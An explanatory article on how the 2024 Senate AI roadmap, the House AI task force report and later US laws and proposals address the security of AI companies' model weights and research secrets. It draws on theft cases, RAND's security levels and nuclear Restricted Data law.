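# AI lab security in the 2024 Senate AI roadmap and House AI Task Force report

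## The two reports and what an AI company has that could be stolen

In 2024 two bipartisan groups in the United States Congress published broad plans for artificial intelligence (AI) policy. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group issued the first, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), on 15 May. It is usually called the Senate roadmap. The group's members were the Democrats Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, and Martin Heinrich, and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. The Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, led by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu, published the House report on 17 December. Both documents cover many subjects, including jobs, health care and intellectual property, and a small part of each concerns lab security, meaning the physical, computer and personnel measures that protect an AI company's models,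 secrets and systems from thieves and spies.

### What a thief would want

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is, for practical purposes, a very long list of numbers called model weights. Before training, these numbers are more or less arbitrary. During training, the model makes predictions about a vast body of text and other data, and a program measures the errors and nudges each number in the direction that would have reduced them. After an enormous number of these steps, the weights encode what the model has learned. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the policy research organisation RAND, identifies them with the core intelligence of an AI system.

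Whoever copies a model's weights can run the model. The developer has paid for months of computing, for data and for researchers, while the thief pays for the copying and for enough chips to run the model, which takes far less hardware than training did. This is why RAND calls the weights the "crown jewels" of a developer's work. The developer also cannot supervise a stolen copy. Customers normally reach a model through the company's servers, where the company can refuse a request, record it or close the account. A thief can run the model without these controls and retrain it until it stops refusing requests, and the developer cannot revoke the copy.

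In 2024, people disagreed about how much harm such a copy could do. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that Daniela Amodei, president of the AI company Anthropic, said her company's latest technology would probably not do great harm to society in someone else's hands, though it might speed up something for a bad actor later. Studies by OpenAI, Anthropic and others over the previous year had found AI not significantly more dangerous than a search engine. In *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, from the technology outlet VentureBeat, Sella Nevo, one of the researchers behind RAND's work, said that models could plausibly have significant national security importance within two years, for example because malicious actors might use them to develop biological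 weapons.

Amodei and Nevo could both be right, since she was describing the models of 2024 and he their successors. But Nevo's position meant that Congress would have to act on a forecast, because a company that starts to strengthen its defences only once its model has become dangerous has already left that model exposed. The forecast concerned frontier models, which RAND defines as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones at the time of their development.

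A rival that steals a model's weights gets one finished model but still has to work out how to build a better one. For that it needs algorithmic secrets, the unpublished training methods and research findings that would help it build a comparable model. They might include a cheaper way to train, a recipe for preparing data, or the knowledge that an obvious approach fails. These secrets are harder to protect than weights. The weights of a large model can fill hundreds of gigabytes or more, and a company can keep them on a few machines and watch for large transfers. But a research finding may fit in a paragraph, and colleagues have to discuss it to use it.

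### How a company can lose it

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details about the design of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work. He did not reach the systems where the company houses and builds its AI, according to the two people who described the breach to The New York Times. OpenAI's executives told employees at a meeting in April 2023 but did not tell the public, reasoning that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They did not tell the FBI because they believed he was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

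SecurityWeek's *Hacker Stole Secrets From OpenAI* dates the Times report to 4 July 2024, seven weeks after the Senate roadmap and more than five months before the House report. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had attended the senators' first expert forum in September 2023, five months after the staff meeting. The company may have told the senators about the intrusion in private, but the public and the police had depended on its own judgement of whether the intrusion mattered.

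Some people inside OpenAI saw the breach differently. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical programme manager there, sent the board a memo after the breach arguing that the company was doing too little to keep the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in the spring of 2024. He called the dismissal politically motivated; The Star also reports that the company denied his security concerns had led to it. The evidence for the intrusion comes from anonymous accounts, but they agree that the hacker took know-how and no model.

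An insider can steal a company's secrets without breaking in. Linwei Ding, a Chinese national whom Google hired as a software engineer in 2019, had authorised access to confidential material about the supercomputers on which Google trains and runs large AI models. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* summarises the allegations federal prosecutors made against him in March 2024. They said Ding uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal cloud account from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023. He allegedly evaded the software Google uses to detect confidential data leaving the company by copying data from its files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converting the notes into PDFs and uploading those. In December 2023 he allegedly let another employee scan his badge at a Google building so that he would appear to be at work in the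 United States while he was in China.

An early-stage Chinese technology company offered Ding the post of chief technology officer in June 2022, a few weeks after the first upload, and by May 2023 he had founded his own company. Prosecutors said one of its documents mentioned his experience with Google's computing platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

The grand jury indicted Ding on four counts of theft of trade secrets on 5 March 2024, almost two years after the first upload. The case became public the next day, ten weeks before the Senate roadmap. In February 2025 prosecutors expanded the charges to seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, and on 29 January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on all fourteen. By the time of the trial, the evidence covered more than two thousand pages and included detailed descriptions of Google's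 own AI chips and of the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. An FBI official quoted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* called the verdict the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

The espionage convictions lasted less than seven months. To prove economic espionage, prosecutors have to show that the thief intended or knew that his conduct would benefit a foreign government. They had cited Ding's application for a government-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai and his intention to help two entities controlled by the Chinese state. On 20 August 2026, Judge Vince Chhabria found this evidence insufficient and threw out the seven espionage counts, but he let the trade-secret convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*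 (2026). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000. Each trade-secret count carries a maximum of ten years. The standard sentencing range was zero to six months, but according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the judge thought that too low for what he described as a systematic and brazen theft.

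The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. On 19 October 2026 the State Department imposed sanctions on his company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology; on the start-up programme MiraclePlus, which had invested in it; and on three entities linked to MiraclePlus. The department said Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in or benefited from significant theft of trade secrets, a finding that does not depend on any benefit to the Chinese state. China's commerce ministry objected and denied that the country's progress in AI owed anything to stolen secrets, in a statement quoted in Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

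The Ding case showed Congress that existing law was enough to convict an AI engineer who took his employer's secrets. But the conviction came late, and the espionage charge, which most closely matches lawmakers' fears about China, has so far failed in court. A person who steals for his own start-up may well strengthen a rival state without provably intending to. Prosecution also does not strengthen a company's defences. Companies cannot simply refuse to employ people from rival countries, because federal and California law forbids OpenAI, for instance, to exclude workers for their nationality. Its head of security, Matt Knight, told the Times that the company needed the best minds and accepted that this carried some risk.

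Attackers can also reach an AI company through its suppliers. AI companies rent data centres, buy chips and network equipment, build on software that outsiders maintain and give contractors access to parts of their work. An attacker who controls one of these suppliers may gain its access, and the AI company may see nothing unusual. In June 2024 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, testified in Congress about how Chinese hackers had used Microsoft's systems to launch a wide-ranging attack on federal networks. The agencies could do little about a weakness in Microsoft's systems, and an AI company that keeps its weights on a cloud provider's machines similarly depends on that provider's security.

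A rival can systematically copy a model's answers without breaking into the developer's systems. It opens ordinary accounts, sends the model a very large number of well-chosen questions, and trains its own model on the replies. This is called distillation, and developers also use it legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. The copy is imperfect because the rival obtains neither the weights nor the training methods, but it can acquire much of the original's skill at a fraction of the cost. Securing the weights does not prevent this. The developer has to spot the pattern in its customer traffic and close the accounts, and it is sometimes hard to tell a copyist from a heavy user. The Senate roadmap contains no proposal on distillation.

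As far as the public record shows, neither the OpenAI hacker nor Ding took any model weights. The cases involved research discussions and supercomputer designs, so even perfect protection of the weights would not have prevented either loss. Yet public discussion of theft in 2024, when both congressional documents appeared, centred on an adversary obtaining a finished model. Weights may still be the more valuable target, and a competent spy service would not reveal that it had stolen them. But proposals that protect only the weights leave out the kinds of loss for which there was evidence.

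### How the two groups worked

No single Senate committee is responsible for AI, and the four senators set up their working group early in the Congress that sat from January 2023 to January 2025 to complement the committees' work. In the summer of 2023 they organised three briefings for their colleagues, the last of which was the first classified briefing for all senators solely on AI. Between September and December they moderated nine closed-door "AI Insight Forums", which all other senators could attend. More than 150 experts took part. The first forum brought together Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia and Jack Clark of Anthropic, along with trade union leaders and civil rights advocates. Most of the later forums covered one or two subjects each. The eighth was on risks from AI and the ninth, on 6 December, was on national security.

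The forums ended three months before the Ding indictment and seven months before the OpenAI story. The experts who advised the senators could draw on general knowledge of espionage, but they had no public case of theft from a leading AI company to examine. The classified briefing may have gone further. The resulting roadmap is 31 pages long and covers lab security mostly in its sections on safeguards against AI risks and on national security.

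The House group worked later and wrote a longer report. Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, created the group in February 2024 with 24 members, twelve from each party, and it heard from more than 100 experts. Its report contains 66 findings and 89 recommendations, although the cover letter gives 85 recommendations. Bloomberg Government's *AI Innovation, Guardrails Outlined in Bipartisan House Roadmap* (2024) counted more than 150 findings and recommendations together, which fits either figure. Because the House group finished in December, it could draw on the Ding indictment, the press reports about OpenAI and RAND's study of weight security, none of which were available to the Senate forums.

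Members of Congress had also encountered the issue of model theft well before either report appeared, in a letter, a hearing and a proposed framework. The table lists all three with the other events.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 June 2023 | Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley write to Meta about the leak of the weights of LLaMA, a model that Meta had meant only for approved researchers |
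| Summer 2023 | The Senate group holds its three briefings |
| 25 July 2023 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, tells a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the AI supply chain the country must secure includes the models on companies' servers |
| 13 September 2023 | First Senate forum |
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs an executive order on AI |
| 6 December 2023 | Ninth and last Senate forum, on national security |
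| 20 February 2024 | House leaders create the Task Force |
| 6 March 2024 | Prosecutors announce the Ding indictment |
| 16 April 2024 | Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King propose a framework for extreme AI risks, with cybersecurity standards for developers of frontier models |
| 15 May 2024 | The Senate group publishes its roadmap |
| 30 May 2024 | RAND's newsletter presents its report on securing model weights |
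| 4 July 2024 | The New York Times reports the OpenAI intrusion |
| 24 October 2024 | President Biden signs a national security memorandum on AI |
| 17 December 2024 | The House group publishes its report |

Neither document is binding, because neither is a bill and neither chamber voted to turn its group's proposals into rules. No AI company had to change its security practices as a result. The senators addressed most of their proposals to "the relevant committees", which they encouraged to consider a question, explore whether a need existed or develop legislation. These proposals would have legal effect only if a committee drafted a bill, both chambers passed it and the president signed it (or Congress overrode his veto). Agencies that already have the authority can act sooner, and companies can act at any time, with or without a congressional report.

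Shortly before publication, Schumer said the Senate would not wait for one comprehensive law and planned for different committees to turn the roadmap into legislation (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024, *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*). This suited a subject that cuts across committees, but it also meant that no committee in particular was responsible for lab security, and that a proposal could lapse without anyone having to vote against it.

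Bills that have not passed expire when a Congress ends, and the 118th Congress ended on 3 January 2025. The Senate's committees had less than eight months to act on the roadmap, much of it in an election season. The House task force published its report 17 days before the Congress ended, so in practice it was writing for the next one, when Republicans would control both chambers and the White House. Schumer's control of the Senate's agenda had given the roadmap much of its weight, and he lost the post of majority leader that January.

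## Security standards for AI companies

One line of the Senate roadmap is relevant to how well AI companies protect their own buildings, computers and staff. In the chapter on safeguards against AI risks, the Senate AI Working Group encouraged committees to support the development of methods for testing and evaluating AI systems. It listed red-teaming (having people attack a system to find its weaknesses), sandboxes and testbeds, auditing standards, bug bounties, and "physical and cyber security standards". It also encouraged committees to consider ways to support this work, "including through the federal procurement system".

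The wording does not specify whether the security standards would apply to AI products, such as a model that should resist tampering, or to the companies that make them. Everything else in the list concerns product testing, but the word "physical" suggests the companies, since they have premises to secure. The line does not mention theft, model weights or research secrets, so a committee could have acted on it in full without better protecting any AI company against theft. The senators also advised companies not to release systems that fail to meet industry standards, but this does not prevent theft, because a thief can take an unreleased model.

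The suggestion about procurement was more practical. The government cannot easily order a private company to hire guards, but it can require them in its contracts with that company. Elsewhere in the roadmap, the senators wanted the government to test AI systems against the relevant standards before buying them, and to streamline its purchases of systems that passed. If those standards included security, a developer with good security could sell to the government sooner.

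The House Task Force said that, in general, industry should lead in writing AI standards, companies should adopt them voluntarily, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) should support the work. NIST is the federal agency that publishes technical standards and guidance, including much of the computer security guidance that American companies use, but it cannot punish companies that ignore them. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group also wanted to strengthen NIST, and its proposed emergency funding covered the agency's AI testing facilities, the AI Safety Institute and a backlog of building repairs.

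There is a good case for the voluntary approach. Engineers inside AI companies know their systems better than any official does, and a detailed rule written for the companies of 2024 might have fitted badly by 2026. The case against it is that the public could bear much of the harm from a theft. RAND's researchers observed that general security frameworks, including NIST's own, increasingly leave each organisation to define its needs, so organisations reach very different ideas of what counts as secure. They thought this reasonable, perhaps even beneficial, where a company is answerable only for its own economic well-being. It is harder to defend where a theft would endanger the public, since a company deciding how much to spend on security has no commercial reason to count the harm to others. The strength of this objection depends on how soon models become dangerous in the wrong hands.

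The voluntary approach still has supporters in the House. On 22 October 2026, Republican Pat Harrigan and Democrat George Whitesides introduced a bill that would have NIST and industry define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for detecting and preventing them, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. The Senate roadmap does not address distillation attacks.

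### RAND's attackers and security levels

An agency that wanted to follow the senators' suggestion in 2024 would have needed a text to put into its contracts, and the most detailed candidate was RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND published an interim version in 2023 and the final report on 30 May 2024, fifteen days after the roadmap. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior information security staff from frontier AI companies and six government information security specialists. They limited the study to weights partly because weights are easier to protect than a company's other secrets, since the files are very large and most people who work with a model need only its outputs.

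RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked irreversibly. It cited Meta's LLaMA, the subject of the senators' 2023 letter, and a model from the French company Mistral that leaked in January 2024.

The researchers compiled a list of 38 "attack vectors" in nine categories, each a way of getting closer to a company's weights. They included a vector if they found evidence that attackers had used it in the real world, if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several experts reported cases that remain secret.

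| Category | Vectors | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploits flaws in the company's software |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Obtains or guesses the login of someone with access |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Breaks the system that checks logins and permissions |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finds a badly configured system or a less protected copy |
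| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Exploits machine-learning software, or rebuilds the model from its answers |
| Non-trivial access to data or networks | 3 | Eavesdrops, or reaches networks that have no outside connection |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Enters a building or handles a device |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Goes through a supplier of equipment, code or services |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribes, extorts or plants an employee |

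RAND's list of attacks includes distillation, which is specific to AI, as well as armed break-ins and military takeovers, which ordinary company security plans do not cover. RAND concluded that strong defenses against one category of attack do not protect a company against another. For example, a company with excellent software security but careless hiring is still open to theft.

Experts then scored each vector from 1 to 5 for how likely each of five classes of attacker was to succeed with it against an average technology company with ordinary defences. RAND defined a security level to match each class.

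| Level | Operations the defences should stop | Who might mount them |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, and more experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic attempts | Individual professional hackers, and capable groups for whom the company is a low priority |
| SL3 | Serious efforts by criminals or insiders | Well-known criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
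| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Many intelligence agencies, in operations that the top states can mount more than 100 times a year |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The same top states, in rare operations that they tailor to one target |

The lower security levels rest on firmer evidence than the upper ones. The experts largely agreed about digital break-ins and about what weaker attackers can do, but differed widely over physical access, suppliers, the recruitment of insiders and the abilities of states. Eight of the 38 attack vectors were probably feasible for states but out of reach for the three weaker classes of attacker, so the disputed judgements matter most for SL4 and SL5, the levels most relevant to lawmakers' fears about China. RAND thought its estimates were more likely to understate the danger than exaggerate it, since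 many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the major state operations they knew of had never become public. Outsiders cannot check that claim, but it is plausible because attackers of this kind often stay inside a network for years before anyone notices.

A company reaches SL1 largely by using modern commercial products and cloud services properly. RAND advised against building security tools in-house at this stage, since they are more likely to add weaknesses than remove them. SL2 requires good basic security practice in every department and on every server, including old ones. The company must also gather all copies of the weights onto a limited number of controlled and monitored systems. Many later protections depend on that step because a company cannot monitor copies if it does not know where they are. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND named them as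 one of the biggest risks to a company at that level.

SL4 adds isolated storage for the weights, protection against eavesdropping and hardware that limits how fast data can leave. The limit works because a single answer may take up only a few thousand bytes, while the weights take up terabytes. If the hardware lets out only one megabyte a second, a thief needs more than eleven days to remove one terabyte, and the company has that long to notice. RAND also included confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted while a chip processes it, and specialised hardware for every outside connection.

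### What SL3 asks of a company, and who could check it

The change from SL2 to SL3 is easiest to see in how employees access model weights. Suppose an engineer wants to test a faster way of running her company's newest model. At SL2, she may be able to reach the weights on a server if she has permission and logs in with a hardware key. The company records what she does, but if she is dishonest or someone has taken over her account, it may discover the theft only afterward.

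At SL3 the engineer works through a software interface that lets her use the weights but makes them hard to copy. She may need a colleague's approval before she can start. Automated checks look for unusual activity while she works, and staff also review sensitive sessions by hand. The weights sit on dedicated machines in a data centre that is always locked or guarded, and guards regularly search it for intruders and hidden devices. A criminal who blackmails the engineer gains only her narrow access. RAND could put insiders and criminal syndicates at one level partly for this reason, and partly because it observed that strong defence against either takes about the same investment.

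Under SL3, the company also runs an insider threat programme, sets decoys to detect intruders, and requires its suppliers to meet its own level of security. It limits how many queries each account can send to the model and blocks suspicious ones, which slows distillation, although a rival can spread the work over many accounts. It hires an elite outside team to attack its systems and gives the team substantial funding and access to designs and code. Two independent layers of security protect the weights in case one fails.

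An inspector could confirm much of this by checking for guards, locked rooms, access lists and logs. It is harder to tell whether these measures would stop a determined insider. The outside attack team comes closest to testing that, but the company chooses and pays the team. RAND did not propose an inspectorate. It described its benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and warned that judging whether a real system meets them is difficult and even controversial.

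Two items in SL3 point to a scheme with inspectors. RAND asked companies to implement NIST's Special Publication 800-171, a set of controls for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information, and later to adopt the top tier of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the Pentagon's programme for checking its contractors. Crowell & Moring's *Finally, The CMMC Final Rule* (2025) describes its three tiers. At Level 1, a contractor assesses itself every year against 17 requirements. Level 2 has 110 requirements. Depending on the contract, the contractor assesses itself annually or a certified outside assessor does so every three years. Level 3 adds 24 more, which the Pentagon's own assessors check every three years.

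CMMC would need to change before it could serve AI companies. Its assessors check whether a contractor protects the government's information, but a developer's model weights are its own property. A company could therefore pass while protecting its weights poorly, unless they were on the same systems as the government's information.

On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon also suspended the second phase of CMMC, which from 10 November would have made outside assessments a condition of contracts involving sensitive information. Contractors must still follow the rules, assess themselves and affirm each year that they comply, according to Holland & Knight's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (2026). The department's chief information officer said the reason was the burden on contractors, especially small ones. The Small Business Administration backed him and put the cost for an individual business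 at close to $600,000. That is a serious objection for a machine shop but a weak one for a frontier AI developer, which may spend billions of dollars on research, yet the suspension applies to both.

SL3's strictest controls protect the model weights, so they would have done little against Linwei Ding or the OpenAI hacker, though an insider threat programme might have caught Ding's uploads from Google sooner. RAND's study did not cover the confidentiality of designs and code.

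In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposed a matching scale of five "insight security levels" for unpublished methods and know-how. It identified 44 attack vectors. The central principle is compartmentalisation, in which a company divides its research so that few people or systems hold a complete secret. The third level introduces formal classification of research, separate compartments and controls on insiders. RAND thought most frontier developers might already follow practices similar to those at the lower levels.

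The drawback of stricter security is that it restricts how researchers work. At the third level, a company would probably have to split a staff forum like OpenAI's into smaller groups. At the top two levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues foresaw isolated facilities, intensive vetting and limits on travel, remote work and communication. Some of these measures might need government support and years of preparation. A company that adopted them all might protect its lead over rivals but lose part of it through slower research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues left each company to decide which of its insights justified the restrictions.

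### Proposals from Anthropic and Gladstone AI

Companies had proposed their own standards before the Senate forums began. Anthropic published *Frontier Model Security* on 25 July 2023, the day its chief executive testified to the Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Its main proposal was two-party control, under which nobody has permanent access to critical systems. An employee who needs access asks a colleague for it, gives a business reason and gets it for a limited time. Anthropic wanted this for every system involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying frontier models, not only those that store the weights. It argued that even small AI companies could do this.

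Its other proposal was to extend two existing sets of software practices to AI, NIST's Secure Software Development Framework and the supply chain standard SLSA. Together they create a chain of custody, a record that lets someone trace a model in use back to the company that built it. This protects mainly against tampering along the way, and would do little to deter a thief who wants to run a stolen copy himself.

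Anthropic also explained how procurement could enforce such standards. A 2021 executive order had led the government to set security guidelines for the software it buys, and software makers invested heavily to meet them and keep their federal contracts. AI developers rent much of their computing from cloud companies that also sell to the government, so conditions on the cloud companies would reach AI developers without government contracts. Anthropic compared this effect to broad market regulation. The argument applies best to the machines that a cloud company controls, and much less to an AI developer's own staff, offices and laptops.

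Anthropic thought the measures could start as voluntary arrangements and that governments might later make them compulsory. It has since adopted some of them. In 2025, when it strengthened protections under its own safety policy, it listed two-party authorisation and limits on how much data can leave its systems among its new security measures. It said it might remove the measures if it determined that a model did not have the capabilities that had triggered them. The main argument for an outside standard is that it would take that decision away from the company, which is probably also the main reason companies prefer their own.

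In March 2024, Gladstone AI, a small American consultancy, released an action plan commissioned by the State Department. The plan called for interim safeguards on frontier AI development, followed by legislation that would set safety and security duties and create a federal agency to license developers. The agency would check compliance, and a developer that failed an inspection could lose its permission to operate. Licensing would also give officials control over the pace of a fast-moving industry at a time when experts disagreed about how dangerous its products were. The Senate roadmap, published two months later, asked committees to consider rules based on what AI systems can do, but did not ask for a licensing agency.

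Federal policy has since moved further from the idea. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order under which developers may voluntarily give the government early access to their most advanced models. The order states that it authorises no compulsory licensing or permits, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. On 10 November, Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler introduced a bill that would require government reviews before release. The reviews would look for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, so a model could pass even if its developer had not secured its servers against theft.

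### Duties that have followed

The legal duty closest to the senators' 2024 suggestion came through defence procurement. On 18 December 2025, a provision titled "Physical and cybersecurity procurement requirements for artificial intelligence systems" became law as part of the annual defence authorisation act. Its title covers every element of the suggestion, though this does not prove that the provision came from it. The provision, U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), directs the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for the AI that the Pentagon acquires, and then to change the Pentagon's contracting rules so that companies that develop, deploy, store or host that AI must follow the framework.

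Section 1513 covers weights by name, along with source code, training data and "details of any methods and algorithms" used to develop the system, so it includes the algorithmic secrets that RAND's 2024 study left out. The protections must be proportionate to the national security risk if someone stole or tampered with the AI. For the most capable systems, the strictest tier must offer protection similar to that of national security systems, the networks the government uses for work such as intelligence and military command. Congress adopted the same principle as RAND, matching defences to attackers, but did not use RAND's levels.

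It also told the Secretary to weigh the benefit of greater security against the drawbacks of slowing AI development, which gives the Pentagon room to ask for less than the strictest tier implies. Lawmakers set no deadline for the framework itself, but they required a progress report to the defence committees within 180 days, by mid-June 2026. They told the Pentagon to build the framework, as far as feasible, as an extension of existing schemes such as CMMC. *CMMC for AI*, a law firm commentary on Mondaq, predicted that CMMC would apply to the whole defence industrial base. Four weeks after the progress report was due, the Pentagon suspended the outside assessments that would have checked whether contractors' claims were true.

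Section 1513 is also limited because it covers only AI systems that the Pentagon has acquired and the components that went into them. A developer's newest model, still in testing and not yet for sale, is not covered unless it shares components or servers with a model the Pentagon uses, even though it is the model a rival would most like to steal. The Pentagon's influence through procurement also depends on its relations with developers. In May 2026 it announced AI agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, but left out Anthropic, with which it was in dispute over limits on the military use of Anthropic's models.

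A bill introduced on 29 September 2026 by two senators, the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand, would tighten the arrangement. It would cover companies seeking or holding at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts, if they or the developer of the model they use had spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), these companies would have to report how they vet staff, control access, secure their supply chains and prevent the theft of models and weights. They would recertify the information at least every 90 days and report acute national security risks within 72 hours. The bill would set no minimum standard for these defences, and its guidance on insider threats would be voluntary, as Vincent (2026) also reported in *Bipartisan Senate bill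 would push DOD to expand its oversight*. The bill has gone to the Senate Armed Services Committee and is not law.

Civilian agencies have used their contracts to protect government data rather than developers' model weights. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, issued a clause on 28 September 2026 for its purchases of large language models, effective 19 October. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) explains that the clause applies where government data goes into a model or comes out of one. It also requires contractors to pass some of the duties on to their subcontractors.

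California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models above a very high threshold of computing power to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, the company's cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. SB 53 thus covers the unreleased models that Section 1513 largely misses, and it applies whether or not the company sells to the government.

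The law's requirements are much weaker. The state sets no minimum level of protection, so a company complies if it publishes modest practices and follows them. Its descriptions can be general, since publishing the details would help an attacker. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, a small sum for companies of this size. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. Under this definition, a company would not have to tell the state about a theft by a foreign intelligence service that had injured no one. OpenAI similarly did not tell the public about its 2023 intrusion.

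The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has the widest membership and the least legal force. President Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to police themselves through internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. None of these commitments is specific to model weights, and no court can enforce them. The auditor could still matter for lab security, since the Pentagon's programme lost its independent checking in July. But a company that may choose the standard it is audited against can choose one that leaves out the theft of its models.

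## Classifying a powerful model as secret

Every measure described so far leaves a model in its developer's hands. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group also raised a more drastic possibility, that the government might treat some privately built models as state secrets. In one sentence of the roadmap's national security chapter, the group encouraged committees to develop a framework for determining when an AI system would pose so grave a risk "if acquired by an adversary" that it should be classified. The framework would use "approaches such as how DOE [the Department of Energy] treats Restricted Data", the legal category for secret nuclear information.

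The roadmap does not explain where the idea came from. Its summary of the national security forum does not mention classifying models, though one of the guests was Charlie McMillan, a former director of Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. The national security chapter of the House report does not include a similar idea.

The senators had a legal reason to look to nuclear law. Under the executive order that has governed ordinary classification since 2009, an official can classify information only if the government owns it, produced it or controls it. A model that a company trains with its own money on rented chips does not qualify. Nuclear information is the main exception, because Congress made it secret by statute no matter who produces it.

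### How Restricted Data works

Congress created the Restricted Data category in 1946 and restated it in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*. The definition, which the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* reproduces, covers all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium; and the use of that material to produce energy. Information leaves the category only when the government removes it, as it has done with much of the information that civilian power stations need.

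The Act defines "design" to include drawings and specifications, the information they contain, and the research and development data behind them. An AI law with a similarly broad definition would therefore cover a company's algorithmic secrets as well as its model weights.

Information counts as Restricted Data because of its subject, regardless of who produced it. On the usual reading, if a physicist works out the dimensions of a nuclear bomb component at home, her result is Restricted Data immediately, even if she has never worked for the government. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

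Under the department's regulations, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy may determine that privately generated information is Restricted Data. They must do so in writing and cannot delegate the decision, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Management of Restricted Data*. The department must then announce the decision in the Federal Register. The notice need not reveal any details, and it must protect the private party's interests as well as national security, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Can information generated by private entities*. Neither the regulations nor any appeals court has settled whether the physicist had a legal duty to keep quiet before the Secretary wrote to her.

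Restricted Data remains classified even if it leaks and appears in a newspaper, and people with authorised access may not confirm it or comment on its accuracy. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) describes it as "never automatically declassified due to its sensitivity". Officials must judge that publication would pose no "undue risk" before they release any of it, and they review their classification guides at least every five years.

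The U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* requires federal investigators to report on a person's "character, associations, and loyalty" before that person gains access, and the department must find that access will not endanger national security. Companies with government contracts or licenses must agree in writing to keep people out until these checks are complete. During a declared war, or after a national disaster caused by an enemy attack, people may start work while the investigators finish. Foreign governments can receive some of the data under formal agreements if the president finds that sharing it will promote security without unreasonable risk. Britain has received American weapons information on this basis since 1958.

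Holders of classified information must also lock documents in approved safes or vaults when they are not using them, and show them only to cleared people who need them for their work. Computers that process the information must have government approval and stay off the public internet.

The U.S. Code sets heavy penalties for people who pass Restricted Data on, whether they hold it "lawfully or unlawfully".

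| Offence | What prosecutors must prove about the person's state of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Passing on the data | Intent to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage | Life in prison; $100,000 fine |
| Passing on the data | Reason to believe that someone will use it to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage | Ten years in prison; $50,000 fine |
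| Acquiring the data | Intent to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage | Life in prison; $100,000 fine |
| Tampering with or destroying records used in certain nuclear work | Intent to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage | Life in prison; $20,000 fine |
| Disclosure by present or former government staff, contractors, licensees or their employees | Knowledge, or reason to know, that the data is Restricted Data and the recipient is not authorised | $12,500 fine |

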